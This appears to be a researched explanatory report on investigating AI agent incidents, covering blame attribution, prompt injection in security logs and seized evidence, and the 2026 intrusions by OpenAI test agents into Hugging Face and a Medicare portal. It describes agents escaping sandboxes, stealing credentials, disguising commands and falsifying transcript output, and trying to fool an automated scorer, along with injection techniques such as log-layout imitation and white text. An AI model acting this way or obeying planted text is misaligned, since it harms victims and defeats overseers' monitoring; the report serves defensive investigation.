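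None of these scores proves a cause, because the reference answers are expert judgements and EMFA has a model predict the effect of a correction without testing it. Other researchers test changes by rerunning the agent. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent choose a step again and measures how the range of outcomes shifts, though its validation used only artificial examples. *ReplayRCA* (2026) credits a diagnosis if the proposed change works on replay, but acknowledges that an effective change may not address the earliest cause. When Chen and colleagues let their automated investigator rerun the system to check its diagnoses, step accuracy rose only from 30% to 33%.

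Which agent is responsible also depends on the definition of responsibility. In the invoice case, the reader stored the letter and the planner relied on it. Under the Who&When definition, the reader is responsible because its mistake on Monday came first. Chen and colleagues would blame a later agent if its job was to catch such errors and it missed one, so they would hold the planner responsible if it was supposed to check bank details. The company can fix both steps in either case, and add the missing check on the bank server.

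### The payment, traced backwards

Suppose the invoice company had kept job numbers, exact prompts and nightly snapshots. Its investigators would start from the bank's record and work backwards. They would mark a conclusion as proved if reliable records establish it and they can find no reasonable alternative, likely if the evidence favours it but an alternative remains, and unsupported if the evidence doesn't favour it over the alternatives.

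The saved prompt from Thursday contains a surprise. The false account number appears in it twice, once in the letter and once in a note that the planner saved on Wednesday after reading the letter. The investigators therefore run the planner 40 times under each of four conditions on a duplicate system, with these invented results:

| What the planner's prompt contains | Payments to the false account, of 40 |
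|---|---|
| Letter and note | 36 |
| Note only | 34 |
| Letter only | 35 |
| Neither | 0 |

Either the letter or the note was enough by itself, so a test that changes one thing at a time can miss both. If they had removed only the letter, they might have concluded that it made no difference. The note came from the letter, though, so both trace back to Monday.

| Conclusion, working backwards | Evidence | Mark |
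|---|---|---|
| The payments agent sent the order | The bank's record, the bank server's log and the agent's log agree | Proved |
| The planner supplied the account number | Both agents' logs contain the message | Proved |
| The number came from the letter or the note | It appears nowhere else in the saved prompt, and a model couldn't guess it | Proved |
| Without them, the planner would have paid the right account | The reruns | Likely |
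| The planner believed that the supplier had changed banks | Its own explanation | Unsupported |
| The letter entered the knowledge base on Monday | Sunday's snapshot lacks it, Monday's has it, and the write log gives the email's identifier | Proved |
| The entry point was the call that downloads attachments | The code has only one route from the inbox, but the program didn't log the call | Likely |
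| No hostile component took part | The hashes match and there are no public warnings | Likely |
| The letter was fraudulent | The supplier denied changing banks | Likely |
| An outsider broke into the supplier's mailbox | The email really came from the supplier's mail system | Unsupported |

The reruns support only a finding of "likely" because the hosted model may have changed since Thursday. The company could have proved the entry point with one more line of logging that recorded the email's identifier whenever the program downloaded an attachment.

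The police will care most about whether the email came from a thief with the supplier's password or from a dishonest employee. The company can't tell from its own records, because either would leave the same email in its inbox. The supplier's mail provider may have a sign-in log that distinguishes them, so the company should ask the supplier on the first day to have that log preserved.

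## Can an AI assistant be trusted to read the evidence?

The invoice company's investigators had one payment to trace and could read most of the records themselves. Hugging Face had far more to read after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff used language models to go through a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. The models reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days.

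The company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 groups. Models also helped decipher most of the encrypted material. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), so investigators had to find the few that mattered among thousands of failures.

A model that reads this fast can still produce findings the records don't support. The evidence can also mislead it, because attackers write part of most security logs and may have written most of the files on a seized computer.

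### Correct answers without evidence

Yun and colleagues tested whether models keep to the evidence they receive. They gave two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 64 cases from their saved runs in AgentDojo's simulated bank. Each case concerned one value in an agent's action, such as an account number. The models had to find the earlier records that contained the value, then identify which of those the agent had cited as its source.

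In one case, the agent read a bill and sent money to the account number on it. The researchers had asked the agent to note its sources before each action, and it noted "in-3". The log stored the bill under a different identifier, "act-01.result", and only a separate table showed that the two referred to the same record.

Sonnet correctly answered, both with and without the table, that the agent had cited the bill. Without the table, this was an easy guess because no other earlier record contained the account number. But if "in-3" had referred to another document, the evidence without the table would have looked exactly the same. Sonnet's answer was a forensic finding only with the table, because another person could then check it.

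In 28 of the 64 cases, the answer depended on the table. In the others it didn't, for instance because the agent had noted no sources. The results for the 28 cases include a simple program that the researchers wrote to match text and look up identifiers:

| Reader | Supported answers | Correctly declined to answer | Unsupported claims | Unsupported claims that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
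| Luna, no table | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Sonnet, no table | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Program, no table | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Luna, with table | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet, with table | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Program, with table | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Luna got two further cases wrong in other ways when it had the table.

Of Sonnet's 26 unsupported claims, 22 were true, so grading only for truth would have given it credit for them. An investigator on a real case has no answer key and can't tell those 22 from the four that were wrong. The investigator could reasonably report such a claim as "likely" and explain the reasoning, but not as established.

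Asking a second model wouldn't have solved the problem, because Luna and Sonnet gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases. The table helped much more, although each model still got 15 of the 64 cases wrong when using it.

The program made no mistakes in any of the 64 cases, with or without the table, partly because it applied the same rules that defined the right answers. It also matches text exactly, so it would miss an account number typed with extra spaces. Still, an investigator who needs to know where a value appears, or which record an identifier refers to, should use a program like this rather than a language model.

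The study covers 13 tasks in one simulated bank. The researchers removed the table on purpose, so the results don't show how often real logs lack one. They also didn't test human investigators, who might make the same guesses.

### Instructions in security logs

A security log records what outsiders send, including web addresses and attempted usernames, so an attacker can put a message to the investigator's model in the same request as the attack. In May 2026, Pandey and Bhujang tested this in *Poisoning the Watchtower* with three tasks: labelling log entries as harmless or malicious, summarising them, and recommending a response.

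The experiment compared four set-ups for the model. The first had no defence. The second put labels around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted. The third used the labels and a filter for suspicious wording, and the fourth used the labels and a fixed set of permitted answers. Each combination of task, set-up and attack style included 120 malicious entries. The table shows the percentage of these attacks that succeeded, averaged over four attack styles.

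| Defence | Labelling | Summarising | Recommending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 38 | 21 |
| Labelled fields | 8 | 31 | 13 |
| Labels and filter | 11 | 19 | 9 |
| Labels and fixed answers | 12 | 16 | 8 |

Summarising was the most vulnerable task under every defence. The most effective attack imitated the log's layout, so the entry appeared to end with an official verdict. It succeeded in 96% of undefended summaries and 38% of those with fixed answers. The undefended summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was necessary. None labelled the entry harmless outright, so a check for the word "harmless" would have missed them.

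Pandey and Bhujang used invented logs and only one model, GPT-4o-mini, which was already old and small by 2026. Their own results show how badly such figures can transfer. Their simulator, based on earlier research, predicted that blunt orders to ignore previous instructions would work on 92% of undefended labelling tasks, but none worked on the real model.

The eight models tested in *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) differed widely in how often they tried to run a command planted in the logs. Each model acted as an agent that reads cloud logs and can run commands to repair faults, and the test software intercepted the commands before they could do any harm. Llama 3.3 70B tried to run the planted command in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When the agents were told to report their findings without making repairs, Llama's rate fell to 30% and every other model's was below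 2%.

Sonnet still tried some other command that Shah's software classed as dangerous in 19.4% of trials, compared with none of 50 trials on harmless logs. Microsoft's commercial filter caught one of the 32 hostile entries and Google's caught none, though both flagged the same text outside a log.

### Planted text in seized files

*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to computers and phones that investigators seize from a suspect. It lists five things a suspect can do to evidence: destroy it, hide it, make it hard to process, falsify it, or add content that takes control of whatever reads it. Prompt injection is a new way to do the last of these.

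Falsified evidence, such as Monday's letter in the invoice case, can get past a filter that looks for instructions because it contains none. An assistant that summarised the case could repeat the supplier's supposed change of bank as fact.

A human check doesn't always help, because people and models can receive different content from the same file. White text on a white page is invisible to someone who opens the document, but a model given the extracted text reads it like any other sentence. Breitinger and colleagues call this a perception gap.

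They demonstrated three attacks with disk images of made-up evidence, using Autopsy, an open-source forensic program, and a small open-weight model, gemma-4-12b. Each image contained a planted note:

- **A false conclusion.** The note claimed that two photographs of rhinoceroses showed triceratopses. The model, which could read the files only as text, reported that there were no rhinoceros pictures and gave the note as its reason.
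- **A false record.** The model wrote a warning on the examiner's computer that the evidence was damaged.
- **A signal to the suspect.** The model contacted an outside web address, which in a real case could reveal that an investigation was under way. In its reasoning, it considered that the note might be an attack, but it complied anyway.

These were single runs, so they show that the attacks are possible but not how often they would work. Some attempts failed because the model never opened the note, and larger models complied less often. The researchers didn't test the large commercial models. They also didn't try to hide the notes, so an examiner who read the files would have seen them.

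The second and third attacks worked only because the examiner had given the model permission to write files or use the network. Withholding those permissions would have stopped both attacks but not the false conclusion. Letting the model see the photographs prevented that conclusion for one of the two models the researchers tried.

### Speed against errors

Hugging Face doesn't report how many mistakes its models made. The most candid account of such mistakes is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the same attack from OpenAI's side. Three investigators from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the attacking agents had exchanged. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading,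 with roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

The analysis agents produced over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever attacker they were reading about. One described an attempt to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face repository without making clear that the attempt was deceptive.

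In roughly 7% of the transcripts, the attacking agents had disguised some of their commands as different ones. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to search for these disguised commands and later found several that the search had missed.

METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but also says that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI. Both claims are plausible, and which matters more depends on how the investigator will use the findings. In the first hours of an incident, following a wrong lead might lead to an unnecessary key change, while missing a real one could do much more harm, so responders can reasonably act on a model's suggestion before anyone has confirmed it. A report that blames a supplier or an employee can wait until a person has checked the records.

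### What to check, and how

A model's omissions are much harder to check than its findings. An investigator can open any record the model names, but confirming that nothing else in 10,000 records matters requires going through the rest. Attackers also benefit most from omissions, as the log summaries show.

| Task | Check |
|---|---|
| Find every record with the false account number | Ordinary search, including variants in spacing |
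| Match a cited identifier to a record | Lookup in a saved table |
| Decode hidden or encrypted text | Repeat the decoding with ordinary code |
| Put events in order | Sort by time, after correcting the clocks |
| Group thousands of similar actions | A person reads samples from each group |
| Set records aside as irrelevant | Search for known warning signs, then read a random sample |
| Summarise a letter or a conversation | A person reads the original |
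| Decide what caused the payment, or who is to blame | A person weighs the records and any reruns |

Random samples are better at revealing a widespread fault than at finding a single missed record. If an investigator reads 300 randomly chosen records that the model set aside as irrelevant and finds none that are relevant, the investigator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records set aside are relevant. But if those records number 10,000 and include one hostile letter, the sample has only a 3% chance of containing it.

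The model should work on a copy of the evidence, with no network access and no ability to change files or run commands. Breitinger and colleagues suggest planting a harmless test instruction first to see whether the model follows it. A model that follows it is unsuitable, but one that ignores it might still follow a better-written instruction.

Choosing the model is harder. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. It advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. The advice is sensible, but several of the models that most readily followed planted text were also open-weight. Neither Shah nor Breitinger and colleagues tested GLM-5.2, so a company that follows this advice should first test its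 chosen model on evidence that contains planted text.

It is also better not to rely entirely on the model under investigation. About 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR used for its analysis. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but couldn't rule them out. A model from another developer could have repeated some of the work.

### What the report should disclose

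METR's report is a good example of disclosure. It names the model, explains why the investigators needed it, describes errors they found late and warns that some anecdotes rest on summaries they couldn't fully verify. Yun and colleagues also recommend that investigators record which evidence the model received for each finding, so that someone who later obtains a missing table can see which findings it affects.

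A reader needs to know which findings a person confirmed, and how. A general statement that "AI tools assisted the investigation" doesn't provide this. In the invoice case, a useful disclosure, with invented figures, might be:

> A language model searched copies of 9,400 log entries and documents for anything connected with the payment. It had no network access and could not change files. The appendix gives its version, settings and instructions. The model selected 31 records. An investigator read all 31 and judged 12 relevant. An ordinary search for the account number found two relevant records that the model had missed. The investigator also read a random sample of 300 of the remaining records and found nothing relevant. No conclusion in this report rests on the model's summary alone.

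## What did investigators learn from the 2026 intrusions by AI agents?

OpenAI ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so investigators could read the attackers' logs, which is rare after an intrusion. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had put each one in a separate sandbox without direct internet access. OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own tests until nine days after the agents first got data out of Hugging Face's systems.

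### Eight weeks of warnings

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Hugging Face's disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchange notes with others and reach the internet without permission | OpenAI's report mentions no wider response |
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring flagged network scanning by test agents | On-call staff let the test continue |
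| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken over an internal package server | They rebuilt the server, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face had detected intruders, who had been inside since 11 July | It cut off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face still didn't know whose model was responsible | It disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its own network | Responders began stopping the tests |
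| 20 July | The two companies found matching evidence | OpenAI began wider containment |
| 21 July | | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | | OpenAI and METR published their reports |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Failing to act was probably the bigger problem. In June, responders worked out that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network, but decided the test could go on. In July, they fixed the flaw the agents had exploited but didn't address the agents' habit of looking for such flaws. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart.

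The invoice company could make the same mistake. If an alert shows the planner agent trying to open the bank server's settings, an employee might close the alert because the planner is the company's own program, without finding out why it tried to open them.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed, which checks agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, although OpenAI now knows what to look for. An alert helps only if somebody acts on it, so it may matter more that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

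### How two companies found that they had the same incident

Hugging Face's disclosure named no model because the company didn't know which one the attacker had used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking about its own data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this a day earlier.)

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account in its own investigation.

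Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July contained no server or account names. If the company had already found OpenAI's server name by then, sharing it might have brought the two investigations together four days sooner. Publishing such details can alert an attacker or expose another victim, but victims can share them privately with the companies concerned.

### Stopping the agents and repairing the damage

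OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. Early on 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI also began rebuilding the affected machines, database and storage.

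Earlier agents had left material from a stolen signing key on the package server. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found this material and used it to regain administrator access. Deleting accounts doesn't stop an attacker who can sign new credentials, so responders also have to replace the key and clear the shared storage.

By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. It found and shut down another saved version on 29 July. An AI bill of materials that recorded each model's lineage and location could have shortened that search.

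Hugging Face fixed the flaws that the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced credentials, including some it had no evidence the attackers had touched. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The intrusion began on a Saturday, which may have slowed the company's first response.

Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents after activity had already fallen sharply, so its containment was not tested against the attack at full strength. According to METR, many agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, and all eleven main coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR doesn't know why they stopped.

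### What the counts rest on

METR based its count of over 70,000 messages and files on a copy of the main message board. The copy held about 20 million entries, of which about 1.2 million began with "zz", the agents' marker for messages. Most of these were fragments of larger files. METR reassembled about 6,000 files and identified 63,000 separate messages, and it believes the entries it couldn't classify contain a few thousand more.

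The figure of about 1,200 agents matches the 1,196 transcripts OpenAI found by searching its test runs for the board's address. To check for missing agents, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It estimates that the agents in its collection produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so the surviving records cover a little over 90% of it.

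The figure of about 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on what counts as taking part. METR used language models for most of the classification, and some agents may have joined only briefly.

Hugging Face used different evidence for its count of about 17,600 actions, which it recovered from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, according to a passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The actions begin on 9 July, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, so the total probably includes preparation.

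The evidence from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to a new package server, also has gaps. METR saw only one transcript and no messages from that period. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, and OpenAI's report dates some events on that server to the minute, so useful records probably still exist.

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights on the server that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages but can't rule it out. Continuously copying the messages to a machine the agents couldn't reach would have removed most of that doubt.

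OpenAI and METR seem to disagree about whether agents falsified the logs. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR counted at least 96 transcripts with disguised commands, and in one of them the output could not have come from the command above it. OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs, but METR's example is convincing evidence that the transcripts it received were not fully reliable. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests.

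### What the agents wanted

The logs show which credentials the agents used, what data they copied and what they wrote to one another, but the agents' motives are a matter of interpretation. OpenAI concludes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent seemed to be mapping out what it could do and wasn't trying to break things.

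METR based its conclusion partly on 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. A language model labelled the reasons in their transcripts, and an agent could have several. It labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' test runs. When it chose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or test runs for about 30%. METR didn't check these labels in detail and says the two motives were often hard to separate, so the evidence doesn't settle which came first.

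There is better evidence about what led the agents to look for a way to cheat, and it doesn't depend on their own explanations. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

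The evidence still doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the attack. Agents given more room to reason were also more likely to join the message board, and hard tasks tend to take longer. A better test would be to run the same model again without the unsolved tasks. METR couldn't do that because OpenAI had locked the main model away, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking the model was sensible containment, but a company could instead keep one copy on an isolated machine for approved experiments.

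OpenAI did test a different change by running ExploitGym with the software and system prompt it uses for customers. With this setup, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI calls related experiments preliminary and doesn't identify the tested model in its account.

### What access did the outside investigators have?

OpenAI gave the investigators unredacted transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. Being able to ask for more data made a large difference, because they began with about 285 selected transcripts and received the set of 1,196 only after pointing out gaps.

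OpenAI set the period for METR's investigation as 26 June to 13 July. The agreed questions excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned repairs and the extent of the security damage. METR therefore couldn't assess why staff let the June test continue or what the agents did inside OpenAI's network on 19 July. On both points, the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's report, which METR did not see before publication. METR also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly.

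OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report and limited the report to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits that some decisions about drafting and redaction were influenced by its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators. It stands by its findings, but investigators will face this kind of pressure as long as they need a company's invitation.

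METR wants AI companies to log these incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. According to The Decoder, METR would prefer independent researchers to lead those investigations or at least review them. Investigators should be able to choose which dates they examine and see how the company responded to earlier alerts. The company could still leave unfixed flaws and other people's data out of the published report.

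### The Medicare portal and the duty to notify

A second case involved access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. A parliamentary hearing followed in October.

One to three months passed before OpenAI discovered the access, and another 10 to 40 days before it notified the government. Better monitoring might have shortened the first delay. OpenAI already knew about the access during the second, so that delay depended on how quickly the company investigated and decided to tell the government. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI contacted the victim the day it found the stolen credentials.

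A company can send a first warning before it knows exactly what an agent accessed, which may take weeks to establish. Hugging Face published its disclosure while it was still checking whether the attack had affected customer data. It later reported, in a statement quoted by Schneier on Security, that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and no other customer content.

OpenAI's account changed too. It first described the more capable model as "pre-release", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but the August report calls it a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that such corrections are acceptable if companies date them and explain what changed.

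Data-breach laws generally require the organisation responsible for the data to report a breach. This works if that organisation notices the intrusion, as Hugging Face did. If the company running the agent finds out first, the victim can't report anything until that company tells it, and the two may have no contract that requires a warning. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring the company to notify the victim within a few days of finding credible evidence of an intrusion, even if the investigation is incomplete.

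Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw the complaint. Schneier asks why the authorities haven't charged OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, comparing the case with the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread out of control in 1988. But Robert Morris deliberately released his program onto the internet, while OpenAI was trying to keep its agents off it. Prosecutors might struggle to prove that OpenAI intended the access, although the warnings in June and July could still matter in a negligence claim.

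### Would a hijacked agent be different?

No outsider is known to have directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, whereas in the invoice case a thief's letter misleads the planner agent. The urgent steps are the same in both cases, as they were for the five possible causes of the €48,000 payment. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating whatever runs code, using short-lived credentials and monitoring the accounts that programs use, whether the operator is a person or a model.

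Investigators of a hijacked multi-agent system may face many of the same evidence problems, including incomplete transcripts, unreliable timestamps and logs on machines that the agents can change.

An outside attacker who hijacked an agent would probably be harder to detect than these agents were. METR found that the agents often reasoned about evading automated checks but showed only rare and weak signs of trying to hide from people. The agents also left their plans on a message board that OpenAI could copy. A criminal would have more reason to hide, and investigators would have the hijacked agent's transcript but probably not the criminal's notes.

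OpenAI could also shut down every attacking agent once it knew what was happening. The invoice company can stop its planner, but the thief can still send another letter or use a key already stolen. The company's responders therefore have to expect the thief to react to what they do.

The repairs also differ. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had to change its tests, training and permissions because there was no outsider's text to remove.

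Messages between agents make this distinction less clear. In METR's sample of 100 agents, 25 joined the attack partly because another agent had given them an assignment or a share of the work. Such a message can have the same effect on the agent that receives it as an indirect prompt injection, even if no outsider wrote it. If the invoice company's investigators find that the planner followed a suspicious note, they should trace the note to its source before blaming a thief. If it came from a supplier's letter, they need to protect the inbox and clean the knowledge base. If another agent wrote it without any hostile input, cleaning the knowledge base won't stop that agent from writing it again.
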